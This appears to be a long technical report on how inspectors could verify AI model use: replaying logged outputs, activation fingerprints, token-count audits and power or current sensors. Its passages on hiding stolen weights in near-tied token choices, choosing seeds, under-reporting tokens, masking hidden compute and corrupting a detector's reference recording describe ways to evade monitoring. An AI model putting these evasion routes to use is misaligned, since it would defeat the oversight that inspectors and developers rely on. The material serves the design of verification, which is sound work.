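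The test missed the temperature fault because the honest runs came from two types of chip and differed too much from one another. When the inspector's chips and software matched the developer's, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even that fault. Software mattered as much as chips. One honest setup ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on a different program, and its results differed from the reference about as much as those of the 8-bit fault, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison. The inspector and developer would have to agree beforehand on which program counts as the declared one.

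The main rival method, cross-entropy, measures how unlikely the logged text is, on average, under the declared model. It needs no seed, and it detected the wrong temperature on Qwen3-30B-A3B. But it needs roughly five to ten times as much text to detect faults such as quantisation, and it is easy to evade. When the researchers retuned a compressed model so that this average looked normal, cross-entropy did little better than guessing. Token-DiFR still worked, because hardly any of the many texts with a normal average also fit a known seed.

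A mathematical proof would avoid these statistics, but it is far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a zero-knowledge proof system that takes about 44 minutes per token for Llama 2 7B, a small model.

### From one record to a whole site

The 3,200 daily checks at the invented site cover 480,000 tokens, far more than the tests needed to detect that a developer had compressed its model for all users. The computing would also be cheap, because Karvonen and colleagues put the price of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens. Long prompts would add to the cost.

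A rare substitution is much harder to find. If 0.1% of the records are false, about three of the 3,200 checks will hit one, and the inspector has to recognise each from only 150 tokens. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 32 genuine records would fail on the same day. The inspector could ask for longer records, or add up the scores by customer, machine or hour and look for an unusual group. Rinberg and colleagues warn that no way of grouping is right for every case, because the inspector doesn't know how a cheat has spread the false answers. An entirely different model, which the tests left out, should produce more mismatches with the log than a compressed copy does, and so be easier to catch.

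A replay can fail even when nobody has cheated. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and made the model insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Replay would have flagged it. In November 2025 they tested five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Two gave results in line with what they advertised, while three differed more from the reference. Two of those three used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the gap. A failed replay is a reason to question the developer, who needs a chance to answer before anybody calls it a violation.

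The public could run these tests because Llama's weights are public and the researchers set the temperature to zero, where no seed is needed. Neither condition holds for a model such as GPT-6 Astra in normal use, so somebody has to bring the weights, the seeds and the exact sampling code into the audit room. A developer that knew inspectors tested only at temperature zero could behave honestly only at that setting.

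The largest model tested has 30 billion weights. None of the runs used speculative decoding, a common shortcut in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Karvonen and colleagues sketch how replay could handle speculative decoding if the developer logs whether each token was accepted, replaced or added, but they have not tested this approach.

### Activation fingerprints

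Token-DiFR uses only the output text, so a token on which both models agree provides little evidence of which one ran. A second method, Activation-DiFR, instead compares activations, the lists of several thousand numbers that each layer of the model produces while processing a token. Compressing the model's weights changes the activations slightly, even if the next token stays the same.

Storing every activation would take too much space, so the developer's software multiplies the list a by a random matrix P, which both sides generate from a shared seed, and keeps only the much shorter list f = Pa. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) guarantees that such random projections roughly preserve distances, so lists that were far apart stay far apart. The inspector recomputes the activations, applies the same matrix, and measures the distance between the result and f.

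The gain in sensitivity is large. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation with an AUC of 0.9997, and 16 were enough for the 8-bit cache. In the hardest test, with different chips on each side, an AUC of 0.999 required 7.25 bytes per token. That is 145 terabytes a day at the invented site's ceiling of 20 trillion tokens a day, and it would add less than 4% to the 200 bytes per token that the developer may already have to keep for the boundary fingerprints.

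Activation fingerprints show that the declared model processed the text, but not that it generated the text, which is what Token-DiFR tests. A developer could write any text, run the declared model over it afterwards, and store fingerprints that match perfectly. The fingerprints are still useful against a developer that wants to save chips, because producing them requires running the full model anyway. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods where the stakes are highest. The developer would have to modify its software to record the activations, but not to use Token-DiFR.

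### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

Replay tolerates small differences caused by rounding, and an attacker can use that tolerance to hide data in the model's outputs. Wherever two tokens nearly tie, someone who controls the server can choose between them to send a bit, and the answer will still read normally. Rinberg and colleagues studied how much data an attacker trying to steal the model's weights could extract this way. A stolen copy would invalidate any claim about who uses the model, because whoever held it could run it without the developer's gateway or logs.

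The problem is defined as a game between an attacker and a checker, called the warden. The attacker has a program inside the server and an accomplice outside, and the two may agree on a code beforehand. The program receives a random string of bits, which stands for the weights, and writes an answer meant to encode it. If the warden flags the answer, the attacker loses. Otherwise the accomplice tries to recover the string, and the attacker wins only if every bit is right. A warden counts as secure if it rarely flags honest answers and the attacker can hardly do better than guessing.

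The definition limits how much information any code can send. If the warden would accept A different tokens at some position, the attacker's choice among them can carry at most log₂ A bits. The limit is zero bits with one acceptable token and one bit with two. Without a warden, the attacker could choose any of the 151,936 tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B's vocabulary and send about 17 bits with each, though the text would be gibberish.

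The team measured this limit on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. Their warden scores tokens in a similar way to Token-DiFR, but about 0.1% of honest tokens received the worst possible score, so it also checks how high the model ranked each token. A low-scoring token is "suspicious" if it is near the top of the ranking and "dangerous" if it is further down. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this left the attacker less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, which makes a theft more than 200 times slower.

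The false-alarm rate is uncertain, because the paper gives it as below 1% in the abstract and as 0.01% in its list of contributions. In a daily sample of 480,000 tokens, a 1% rate would flag about 4,800 honest tokens as dangerous, while a 0.01% rate would flag 48. Longer prompts, of up to 12,000 tokens, weakened the warden only slightly, but some current models accept prompts of a million tokens.

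*Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) reports that an attacker can roughly halve the slowdown. The most recent work on detecting the theft of model weights is *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026).

### The remaining leak at the invented site

A 200-fold slowdown of a leak protects a small service better than a large one. Cankaya and colleagues convert the result into bits as 0.5% of 17, or a little under 0.1 bit per token. At the site's full capacity of 400 million tokens a second, the leak could reach 40 million bits, or 5 megabytes, a second. A one-terabyte model would leak in 2.3 days at that rate, or in four days at the declared ceiling of 20 trillion tokens a day.

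This is a worst case in which the attacker controls every answer and the accomplice receives them all. In practice the answers go to 5,000 different organisations. If only one of them, with an equal share of the traffic, is working with the attacker, it receives 4 billion tokens a day, which could carry 50 megabytes. At that rate, leaking one terabyte would take about 55 years. How fast the weights can leak therefore depends heavily on whether the customers are separate organisations, which replay can't establish.

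Fifty megabytes a day is still a lot for a secret smaller than a model. It is enough for dozens of plain-text books and would easily hold the results of an undeclared research project.

Rinberg and colleagues designed their system for a developer worried about an intruder on its own servers. A treaty inspector suspects the developer itself, which makes the system's assumptions harder to satisfy. Like the boundary design, the system needs a complete log, a single exit for data and an unpredictable choice of records. The checking machine must also be trustworthy. The most delicate assumption is that the developer cannot choose the seeds. If it could, it could try seeds until a normal-looking answer carried its hidden message, and every replay would still succeed. The seeds might instead come from the boundary design's jointly generated random numbers. But then customers could not set their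 own seeds, which Karvonen and colleagues recommend allowing so that the public can check a service.

### Making inference exactly repeatable

The cleanest remedy is deterministic inference, which means running a model so that the same request and seed always give the same output, down to the last bit. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is possible on fixed hardware if the software does its arithmetic the same way regardless of how many requests share the batch. The inspector could then check for an exact match instead of using scores and thresholds. A single wrong token would expose a false record, and an attacker could no longer exploit near-ties by choosing between the tokens.

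Cankaya and colleagues point out that many existing systems already repeat their results exactly if the chips, software and batch size stay the same. They say the approach also works in a large commercial service, citing the deterministic software that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published for its V4 model in April 2026. They describe the loss of speed only as "supposedly minimal" and give no measured figure. Even a small loss would matter, since 1% of the invented site's capacity is 2,000 chips.

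Apart from the loss of speed, the developer also has to log the software version, how it split the model across chips, the seeds and the composition of each batch. If the result depends on the batch, the inspector may need other customers' requests in the audit room to check a single request. The inspector also needs either the same type of chip as the developer or a program that imitates that chip exactly. Researchers have built such imitations for individual components, but nobody has yet extended them to the whole process. With either method, when the developer changes its chips or software, the audit room has to change too.

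Two less demanding options would keep the rounding differences but remove the freedom they give the server to choose between tokens. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that when several tokens nearly tie, the server should pick one by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the server send the scores of about 50 leading candidates to a separate device, which adds a little noise and picks the token. The exchange would add microseconds to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds. Neither team has tested its suggestion.

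### What a successful replay establishes

A successful replay gives the inspector good evidence that the model file the developer brought to the audit room, run with the declared settings, produced the logged output from the logged input. To connect that file with anything else, the inspector needs a hash commitment to the weights. Rinberg and colleagues propose a ledger with an entry for every version of a model. If the developer commits to the weights on the day a model passes its safety tests, replay can later show whether the same weights answered a particular request. This also works for internal deployment and could test the claim about internal research in Amodo's example, but it covers only the internal requests that were logged.

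Replay might also show whether a request ran with reduced refusals, a question that OpenAI's access rules raise. If that option changes the weights or adds hidden instructions, the logged answer should fit one version better than the other. Replay won't reveal this if the option only switches off a separate filter, because the model's calculation is the same either way.

The calculation does not use the user's identity. If an analyst at the approved organisation and a thief with a stolen key send the same code and question, and the server uses the same seed, the model will give both of them the same answer and both records will pass. The replay cannot verify the user's purpose either. If the thief falsely writes that the code belongs to his employer, the replay will still reproduce the model's answer, and the record will pass.

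## Token-count audits: how much was the model used?

Replay tests logged answers one at a time, so it can't establish how much the model was used in total. A developer could run the model at twice the declared volume and leave the extra work out of the log, and thousands of logged records could still pass replay. The total also depends on what the parties agree to count.

### One request, several counts

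*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the usage record that OpenAI returned for one request to its model o4-mini in June 2025. The customer sent 130 tokens and the model wrote 2,950, but only 326 of those were the answer the customer saw. The other 2,624 were reasoning tokens, which a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. OpenAI hides this text but bills it as output. The same exchange therefore counts as one request, 326 visible tokens, 2,950 output tokens or 3,080 total tokens, depending on what is counted.

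Hidden reasoning makes up most of the count. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, measured four OpenAI models and found between 25 and 46 reasoning tokens for every answer token. At a ratio of 25 to 1, the invented site would produce only about 1.3 trillion visible tokens a day at its full capacity of 34.6 trillion. A developer that counted only visible answers could therefore run every chip at full speed and report less than a tenth of its ceiling. The invented ceiling covers everything the model writes, including hidden reasoning, and a real declaration would have to state this explicitly.

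The sealed record at the data-centre boundary can't normally establish how many hidden reasoning tokens a model produced, because that reasoning stays inside. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, was an exception because Anthropic returned its full reasoning to the customer in encrypted form. Where a developer does this, the boundary device would fingerprint the encrypted text, and the inspector could use the text's length to estimate the hidden token count from outside the data centre.

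Developers could declare volume in at least five units, and use can grow under a cap on any one of them:

| Unit | What it counts | How use can grow while the count stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Calls that reach the gateway | Each call starts a longer task |
| Input tokens | Text the model reads | The model reasons and writes at greater length |
| Output tokens | Text the model writes | Customers send longer documents, or the developer switches to a larger model |
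| Chip-hours | Time for which chips are in use | Better software gets more tokens from each hour |
| Operations | Individual calculations on the chips | A more efficient model achieves more with each calculation |

Suppose customers of the invented site use the model to scan code, and each scan reads 100,000 tokens and writes 100. At 500 million scans a day, the model would read 50 trillion tokens and write 50 billion, which is 0.25% of the ceiling. If a chip reads three to five times as fast as it writes, the reading alone would occupy roughly 30% to 50% of the site.

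### Why the units drift apart

Batching has the largest effect on chip-hours. At each step, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which takes about the same time for one request as for many. A chip that serves 50 requests together can therefore generate far more tokens per hour than a chip that serves one. Larger batches keep raising output until the chip runs short of memory or computing power.

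Long contexts have the opposite effect. The model draws on all the preceding text to write each new token, so a token at the end of a long document takes more computation than one at the start. The chip also has to store the model's working memory of that document, which leaves less room for other requests in the batch.

The number of operations per token depends mostly on model size. A common rule of thumb is two operations per token for each weight the model uses, one multiplication and one addition. A model that uses 30 billion weights needs about 60 billion operations per token, and a model ten times larger needs ten times as many. An auditor who counted only tokens would not detect a switch from one to the other.

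Caching means storing results so that the chips don't have to calculate them again. If 1,000 requests begin with the same 50,000-token manual, the chips can process the manual once, even though customers sent 50 million tokens. OpenAI's usage record has a separate field for cached tokens. An inspector would need that count to compare input with chip time.

Speculative decoding can raise operations per token while lowering chip-hours. The chips perform extra operations on the small model's rejected drafts, but the answer takes less time because the large model checks several tokens at once.

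Baker and colleagues report that AI workloads achieve anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of a chip's theoretical speed. An hour on a busy chip can therefore contain about 90 times as many useful operations as an hour on a poorly used one. A cap on input tokens, output tokens and chip-hours, set separately for each model, would close most of the gaps in the table. It would not limit how much a customer achieves with each token, and that amount grows whenever the model improves.

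### Audits designed to catch overcharging

Most research on token counts deals with overcharging. Customers pay for reasoning they cannot see, so a dishonest provider could charge for tokens the model never wrote. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that leaves most of the reasoning hidden.

The provider first divides the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It uses a program chosen by the auditor to turn each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning. It joins each token's embedding to its block's embedding and hashes the result. It then hashes these hashes in pairs and repeats this until a single hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the final hash, the root, commits the provider to all the token hashes.

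By default, the customer at first picks 30% of the blocks and 10% of the tokens in each. For each token, the provider supplies the embeddings and the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root. If the auditor calculates the same root from these, the token was on the original list. A provider that only wrote a larger number on the bill would have no embeddings or hashes to supply for the extra tokens.

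The provider could still put filler on the list, so two small neural networks score how well the sampled tokens fit their block and how relevant the block is to the final answer. The provider passes if the scores are high enough. Otherwise, the auditor opens more blocks. If the provider still fails after the last block, the customer can ask to see the reasoning itself.

Detection reached 94.7% when the provider had added three fabricated tokens for every real one, but fell to 40.1% when only 10% of the tokens were fabricated. Genuine reasoning also wanders, and the two networks, tested separately, wrongly rejected about 12% and 17% of honest samples. Confidentiality is also incomplete. When the researchers tried to reconstruct the hidden text from what an audit exposes, they recovered much of the meaning but little of the wording.

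Wang and colleagues avoid the hidden text altogether with a system called PALACE, which estimates the length of the reasoning from the prompt and the answer. The provider supplies examples that include the full reasoning, and the auditor trains a small language model on them. During training, the model earns a reward for each estimate ŷ of a true length y:

reward = max(0, 1 − |ŷ − y| / y)

A perfect estimate scores 1, and an estimate that is wrong by 100% or more scores 0. A separate program sorts prompts by subject and selects the version of the model trained for that subject. The auditor flags a bill if the provider's count is too far from the estimate.

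PALACE, with a base model of 1.5 billion weights, estimated the length to within 33% of the true value for 88% of general questions, but for only 58% to 64% of questions in mathematics, coding and medicine. Errors partly cancel over many requests, and the estimated totals were off by about 5% to 17%.

A third method audits text that the customer can see. The same string can be split into different numbers of tokens. For example, "Morocco" may be one token or three ("Mor", "oc" and "co"). *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) tests whether a provider consistently reports the longer split. The auditor needs the model's probabilities for each next token to estimate how many tokens the model would use on average to write the same text.

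The auditor starts with a score M of 1 and updates it after every answer:

M(new) = M(old) × (1 + λE)

Here E is the reported count minus the expected count, and λ is a small weight. For an honest provider, positive and negative values of E balance, so M does not rise on average. If the provider pads its counts, M tends to grow exponentially. The auditor raises an alarm when M passes 20, which keeps the risk of accusing an honest provider below 5%.

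If λ were 0.07, the value used for a small Llama model, and there were no random variation, one extra token per answer would push M past 20 after about 45 answers. In simulations with that variation, the test caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers. It raised no false alarms in 150 audits of honest providers.

In May 2026, *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues) reported that a dishonest provider could defeat all three of these frameworks. It concluded that token counts must be bound to independently verifiable evidence of actual computation.

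### A usage cap reverses the incentive

Billing fraud overstates use, while a breach of a usage cap understates it. Sun and colleagues express a provider's gain from billing fraud in a formula that, for tokens alone, comes to

P = R × q − A × d

where R is the reported number of tokens, A is the actual number, q is the value per token of the promised service, and d is the value per token of the service delivered. A fraudulent provider raises R above A, or lowers d by running a cheaper model. A developer over its cap needs R to be smaller than A. In the formula, each token it conceals costs it q in lost revenue, unless the customer pays in some other way. Concealment is therefore cheapest for internal use, which earns no revenue in the first place.

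The customer's interest changes as well. A CoIn audit begins when a customer suspects an inflated bill, and a customer who received more than the cap allows has no reason to ask for one. If the inspector ran the same tests on its own initiative, they would perform very differently in the two cases:

| Method | Developer reports too many tokens | Developer reports too few |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn's hash tree | Exposes a count larger than the list | Passes, because a tree built from part of the reasoning is still valid |
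| CoIn's relevance scores | Catch much of the filler | Pass, because the remaining text is genuine |
| PALACE | Flags counts far above its estimate | Flags counts far below its estimate |
| Test by Artola Velasco and colleagues | Catches small, regular padding | Works if E changes sign, but catches little |
| Replay, including the hidden reasoning | Exposes fabricated text | Exposes reasoning cut from a logged request |

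PALACE can detect token counts that are too high or too low because it compares them with an estimate, but the estimate is too rough to enforce a cap. An error of 5% to 17% on 20 trillion tokens is 1 to 3.4 trillion tokens, the work of thousands of chips. The developer can also influence the estimate because it supplies the training examples and writes the answers.

A much simpler predictor that used only the lengths of the prompt and answer did better on totals, with errors of 1% to 2%. Wang and colleagues suspect that it had merely learned the averages of the test collections. That would be enough for an inspector who cares only about totals, as long as the customers' questions stayed similar.

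The test by Artola Velasco and colleagues can also check for under-reporting if the inspector redefines E as the expected count minus the reported one and chooses a new λ. But there is little for it to find, because a developer can't shorten a count much if the model already writes in long tokens, even though it can lengthen one almost at will by splitting words into more pieces.

Replay is more useful here. Each token depends on all the text before it, so if the developer deleted half the reasoning from a record, the tokens after the gap would no longer follow from the text before them, and the mismatch scores should rise. An automated inspector in the sealed room could read the full reasoning and count the tokens. It would not need CoIn's embeddings or PALACE's estimates, which exist because a commercial auditor is not allowed to see the text.

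Neither these methods nor test requests can detect a request that is missing from the log altogether. To find unlogged work, the inspector has to start by examining the chips.

### Reconciling the invented site

Idle chips, training, evaluation or undeclared use may explain the gap of 14.6 trillion tokens a day between the invented site's capacity and its ceiling, and reading prompts may account for part of it. Training produces no tokens for customers, so the inspector needs a common unit for all these uses. Chip-hours are the most practical. Cloud companies already bill in them, and Baker and colleagues suggest counting them with electricity meters on the equipment that supplies power to each server.

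Their general formula converts declared work into time:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × share of peak achieved)

For the writing of tokens at the invented site, the agreed rate replaces the denominator. At 2,000 tokens a second, a chip writes 7.2 million tokens an hour, so 20 trillion tokens take about 2.78 million chip-hours. The site has 200,000 chips and therefore 4.8 million chip-hours a day. Suppose that the model also reads 20 trillion tokens a day, four times as fast as it writes, and that the developer supplies the next three figures:

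| Daily use of the invented site | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Writing 20 trillion tokens | 2,780,000 |
| Reading 20 trillion tokens | 690,000 |
| Training | 500,000 |
| Evaluation of new models | 100,000 |
| Repairs and idle time | 480,000 |
| Unexplained | 250,000 |
| Total | 4,800,000 |

The unexplained remainder equals about 10,000 chips running all day, enough to write 1.8 trillion tokens. This apparently serious discrepancy depends heavily on the assumed chip speed. If the chips were 7% slower than assumed, the declared reading and writing would account for all of it, and if they were 7% faster, the remainder would nearly double. Throughput can also vary during the day, as it did by 1% to 2% when Meta trained Llama 3.

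An inspector who assumes a high speed makes it harder for the developer to hide work by not reporting software improvements. But an honest developer with slower software then could not explain all its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues propose basing the assumption on the best speed achievable in practice and offering the developer technical help to reach it.

Each row also needs its own evidence. An inspector could re-run random segments of training and compare the results with the developer's saved files. Evaluations leave questions, answers and scores that an inspector can replay. Idle time leaves nothing to inspect, so it is the easiest explanation to invent, and inspectors have good reason to check it against power readings.

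The developer now has an interest in overstating some of its work. If customers used only 12 trillion tokens, it could pad the log to the 20 trillion ceiling and free about 46,000 chips for something else. Baker and colleagues expect such false claims to include work listed more than once and calculations the chips never performed. They propose looking for near-duplicate entries, requiring the developer to reuse stored results where possible, checking its code for pointless calculations, and requiring the activations to match on replay. They consider the code check the hardest.

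Here the audits against overcharging are useful again, because they look for padding. Text that the model never generated should also fail a replay. Filler that the model did generate would pass, but generating it would occupy the chips that the developer wanted to free.

### What a 0.03% error rate leaves open

Random checks of the log can limit false records but not rule them out. By the sampling rule for boundary records, 10,000 checks without a failure put the share of false records below about 0.03% at 95% confidence. If false records are of average length, they could still account for up to 6 billion tokens a day, which is the full output of about 35 chips and 1.5 times an average customer's share.

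Checking a sample of records can limit how many records are false, but not how many tokens they contain, because false records can be longer than average. Suppose the site's 20 trillion tokens are spread over 10 billion records, an average of 2,000 tokens each. If 0.03% of the records were false, that would be 3 million records. If each contained 100,000 tokens, they would total 300 billion tokens, or 1.5% of the site's total, and occupy more than 1,700 chips.

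The inspector can correct for this by choosing random positions in the day's running total of tokens and checking the record at each position. A record of 100,000 tokens is then 50 times as likely to be drawn as one of 2,000, and the 0.03% limit applies to tokens. But the correction relies on the lengths the developer states. If the developer lists a long record as a short one, that record is less likely to be drawn, although a replay should expose the false length if it is drawn.

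The inspector could also sample chips instead of the log, by picking a chip and a moment at random and asking the developer for the record of what that chip was doing. Every busy chip-hour is then equally likely to be picked, whether or not the developer logged the work. The inspector needs independent evidence that the chip was busy and a way to tie the record to that chip. Otherwise, the developer could claim the chip was idle or produce a record from elsewhere.

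### Invoices, revenue and cloud bills

The invented site has only 5,000 customers, so an inspector could ask all of them for their invoices and compare each one with the developer's ledger. An invoice for more tokens than the ledger shows would be strong evidence that the developer had understated usage. Even if every invoice matched, the total would only be a minimum, because invoices leave out free or unrecorded use.

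The inspector can also use revenue to estimate how many tokens were sold. Sun and colleagues list a 2025 price of $15 per million output tokens for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At that price, selling 20 trillion tokens a day would bring in $300 million a day, or about $110 billion a year. If audited accounts showed only $30 billion a year from the site, sales at that price could account for no more than 5.5 trillion tokens a day. The developer would have to attribute the rest to discounts, free access or its own use.

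Dividing revenue by the lowest price any customer pays per token gives an upper limit on paid use. The calculation does not work for flat subscriptions, because extra tokens bring in no extra revenue, or for services that bill in units with no fixed value in tokens. For example, the agent company Manus charged $19 a month for 1,900 credits, enough for two or three complex tasks, and the web-search service Firecrawl charged one credit for each page it analysed.

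When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company's bill can confirm the 4.8 million chip-hours available each day, because the company wants payment for every chip-hour and has no commercial reason to understate them. But under a contract for reserved chips, the developer pays the same whether they are busy or idle, so the bill doesn't show how many of those hours were used. There is no such bill when the developer owns the data centre, and the bill is weak evidence when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group.

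Invoices and revenue don't cover internal use, because there is no sale. The developer may charge the cost to a research department, but it records both sides of that charge itself. The cloud bill includes internal use but doesn't separate it from customers' use.

Suppose invoices cover 12 trillion of the hypothetical site's 20 trillion tokens, and the developer attributes the other 8 trillion to its own staff and agents. If the invoiced work also includes a proportional share of the tokens the model reads, the invoices would account for about 2.1 million chip-hours a day. No customer would have a document that could contradict the developer's account of the remaining 57% of the site's chip-hours.

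## Power and current measurements: did the chips do undeclared work?

A chip draws electricity whether it serves a paying customer or the developer's own staff. Electrical measurements could therefore cover internal use too, and help account for the chip-hours that a token reconciliation leaves unexplained.

AI chips report their own power draw, but only through software that the developer controls. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that a dishonest operator could invent the readings, or replay old ones from permitted work while something else runs. They propose that the inspector attach its own sensor to the chip's power cable instead. The developer would then have to change the computation to change the reading. This requires physical access to the hardware, and probably a permanent presence on site to guard the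 sensor.

### Why one power reading fits many workloads

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much work a developer could hide from a perfect power meter. They model a chip's power at time t as

P(t) = r(t) × F(t) + P₀(t)

Here F is the number of arithmetic operations per second, r is the energy each operation uses, and P₀ is the overhead power the chip draws even when it calculates nothing. The inspector sees only P. The developer controls r, so the same reading could come from a few high-energy operations or many low-energy ones.

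The energy per operation depends on the number format, the numbers themselves, where the chip stores them, and the chip's supply voltage, which changes with its clock speed. The format matters because a 32-bit multiplication uses more circuitry than an 8-bit one. The numbers matter because circuits use energy when their transistors switch, and multiplying by zero switches few of them.

On an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, the format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5 and the numbers changed it by a factor of 1.88. Storage changed it by only 4% in this test. The researchers could not vary the voltage, so they assumed a factor of 1.5 for it. The operations they measured used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each.

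### Deriving β, the work a meter cannot exclude

Kimpson and colleagues define β as the largest amount of hidden computation that a power reading cannot rule out, divided by the most computation the chip could do in the declared number format over the same period. If β is 0.1, the developer could hide computation equal to up to a tenth of the chip's capacity in that format.

Suppose the developer declares C operations. An honest run might have used the most expensive numbers and had the highest overhead, so the inspector has to accept any energy total up to that level. A cheat runs the declared work as cheaply as possible, keeps the overhead low, and spends the saved energy on hidden operations:

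hidden operations ≤ [(r_max − r_min) × C + ΔE₀] ÷ r_hidden

The first two r values are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation, and ΔE₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead energy. Dividing by the chip's capacity gives an energy limit on β:

β ≤ h × (r_max − r_min) ÷ r_hidden + b

where h is the share of capacity that the declared work takes up and b is the part due to overhead. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, so

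β ≤ (1 − h) × γ

where γ is the speed of the hidden number format relative to the declared one. β is the smaller of the two limits. More declared work gives a cheat more energy to hide behind but less time in which to use it.

For declared work in a 16-bit format, the A100 used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. Hidden 8-bit multiplications by zero used as little as 0.51 picojoules each and, by the chip's published specifications, run twice as fast. The overhead was uncertain by 41.2 watts, which makes b about 0.26. The energy limit is then about 2.14h + 0.26, and the time limit is 2(1 − h). The two limits are equal when declared work takes up 42% of capacity (h = 0.42), which gives a β of 1.16. β can exceed 1 because the hidden operations run faster than the declared ones.

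This figure is an upper bound because it assumes that every condition favours the cheat as much as possible at the same time. To test what a real schedule could hide, the team compared pairs of ten-second runs that used the same energy. The honest run did its declared calculations on numbers that take a lot of energy to process, then idled. The cheating run did the same calculations on numbers that take less energy and filled the remaining time with undeclared 8-bit work. In the most successful pair, the cheating run hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity and still passed the energy test. The worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

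Both figures overstate how much useful work a developer could hide. The hidden operations in the matched runs were multiplications by zero, which compute nothing useful and used only 0.54 picojoules each. When the team ran 8-bit layers of a real language model on real text, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, so the energy saved by the cheat would have powered only about a fifth as many of these operations.

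### What each restriction requires

Kimpson and colleagues then add restrictions one at a time. Each row of this table keeps the ones above it:

| Restriction | What it requires | Worst-case β |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector checks the number format | The developer declares the format and submits to a check that the declared work ran in it | 1.16 |
| The inspector re-runs the declared work | The developer hands over the work with its data, and the inspector can observe the chip's clock speed and use of memory | 0.34 |
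| Hidden work costs as much as real model layers | Nothing from the developer; the inspector assumes that a cheat wants useful results of this kind | 0.071 |
| The chip never goes cold | The chip keeps its program and data loaded throughout the period | 0.059 |

Even the first row assumes that the declared work ran. A power meter can't establish that, so replay would have to check it. The largest practical obstacle, in the second row, is getting a reliable measure of the chips' clock speed. A developer could lock the clock speed, the chips could report it through a secure channel, or an antenna beside the rack might pick it up, but inspectors can't yet rely on any of these methods. Without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves β at about 1.

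The 0.34 figure also depends on the inspector's chips using almost the same energy per operation as the developer's. Four A100s differed by no more than 2% to 3%, but chips from different manufacturers could differ enough to raise the figure to about 0.54. If the inspector instead knows only that the hidden work uses a 16-bit format, as training a frontier model probably would, β falls from 1.16 to 0.66.

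Across the invented site's 200,000 chips, a β of 0.059 would still equal the full capacity of 11,800 chips, more than the 10,000 that the token reconciliation left unexplained. This is only a rough estimate, because Kimpson and colleagues have no version of the formula for many chips that share power and cooling. They also measured energy in the laboratory using the A100's own counter. An external meter would include losses in power conversion and cooling, which would make β larger.

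Power measurements work better for checking declared idle time. If the developer declares a chip idle, h is zero and only the overhead term remains. The formula then gives a limit of 0.26 of the chip's capacity, or about 0.05 if the hidden operations use as much energy as real model layers. A meter on each chip could therefore expose a developer that declared a fully busy chip idle.

### A test fitted only to declared work

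An inspector can also study how the current rises and falls. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took about 200,000 readings a second. The 23.4 hours of recordings cover idle time, a small language model reading prompts and generating text, ordinary training, several ways of hiding training, and some work unrelated to AI.

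Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and described each by 25 features, such as how the fluctuations are spread across different frequencies. Kimpson then fitted an algorithm called an isolation forest to declared work only (idle time, prompt reading and text generation), so it needed no examples of model training. The algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high score to any window that is separated from the rest after only a few splits. Kimpson set the score threshold so that 5% of the windows in a separate recording of declared work exceeded it.

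The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained hidden training. Some of that training ran as a second program alongside declared inference, using the leftover capacity. Kimpson also ran the detector continuously over a separate day of recordings, with a new window every second and an alarm whenever three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold. That day included 188 complete episodes in which training took turns with inference, for between five seconds and four minutes at a time. The detector caught all of them. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds.

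It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That would be too many for a large site, since the same rate on each of 200,000 chips would produce more than 22,000 false alarms an hour. The rate is also uncertain, because the chip was generating text for only about half an hour of that time and was idle for the rest.

A genuine alarm means the chip did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. The detector's alarm was on almost the whole time the chip did work unrelated to AI. The detector also flagged every window of a run that carried out the steps of training but discarded each update to the model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but does not by itself show that anyone broke the agreement.

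### A corrupted reference recording

The inspector has to record the reference on the developer's own chips, which gives the developer a chance to spoil it. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures, which are obvious, from silent ones. Leaving all idle time out of the reference causes a loud failure, because the detector is then in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time. In a silent failure, the detector misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work.

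Very little training can make the detector fail silently. The recording used to set its threshold contained 340 windows, or about 28 minutes. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to it, the threshold rose so far that the detector missed every window of one disguised run. When training made up 7% of the recordings from which the algorithm learns what declared work looks like, the detector also stopped flagging a separate run that trained the whole model.

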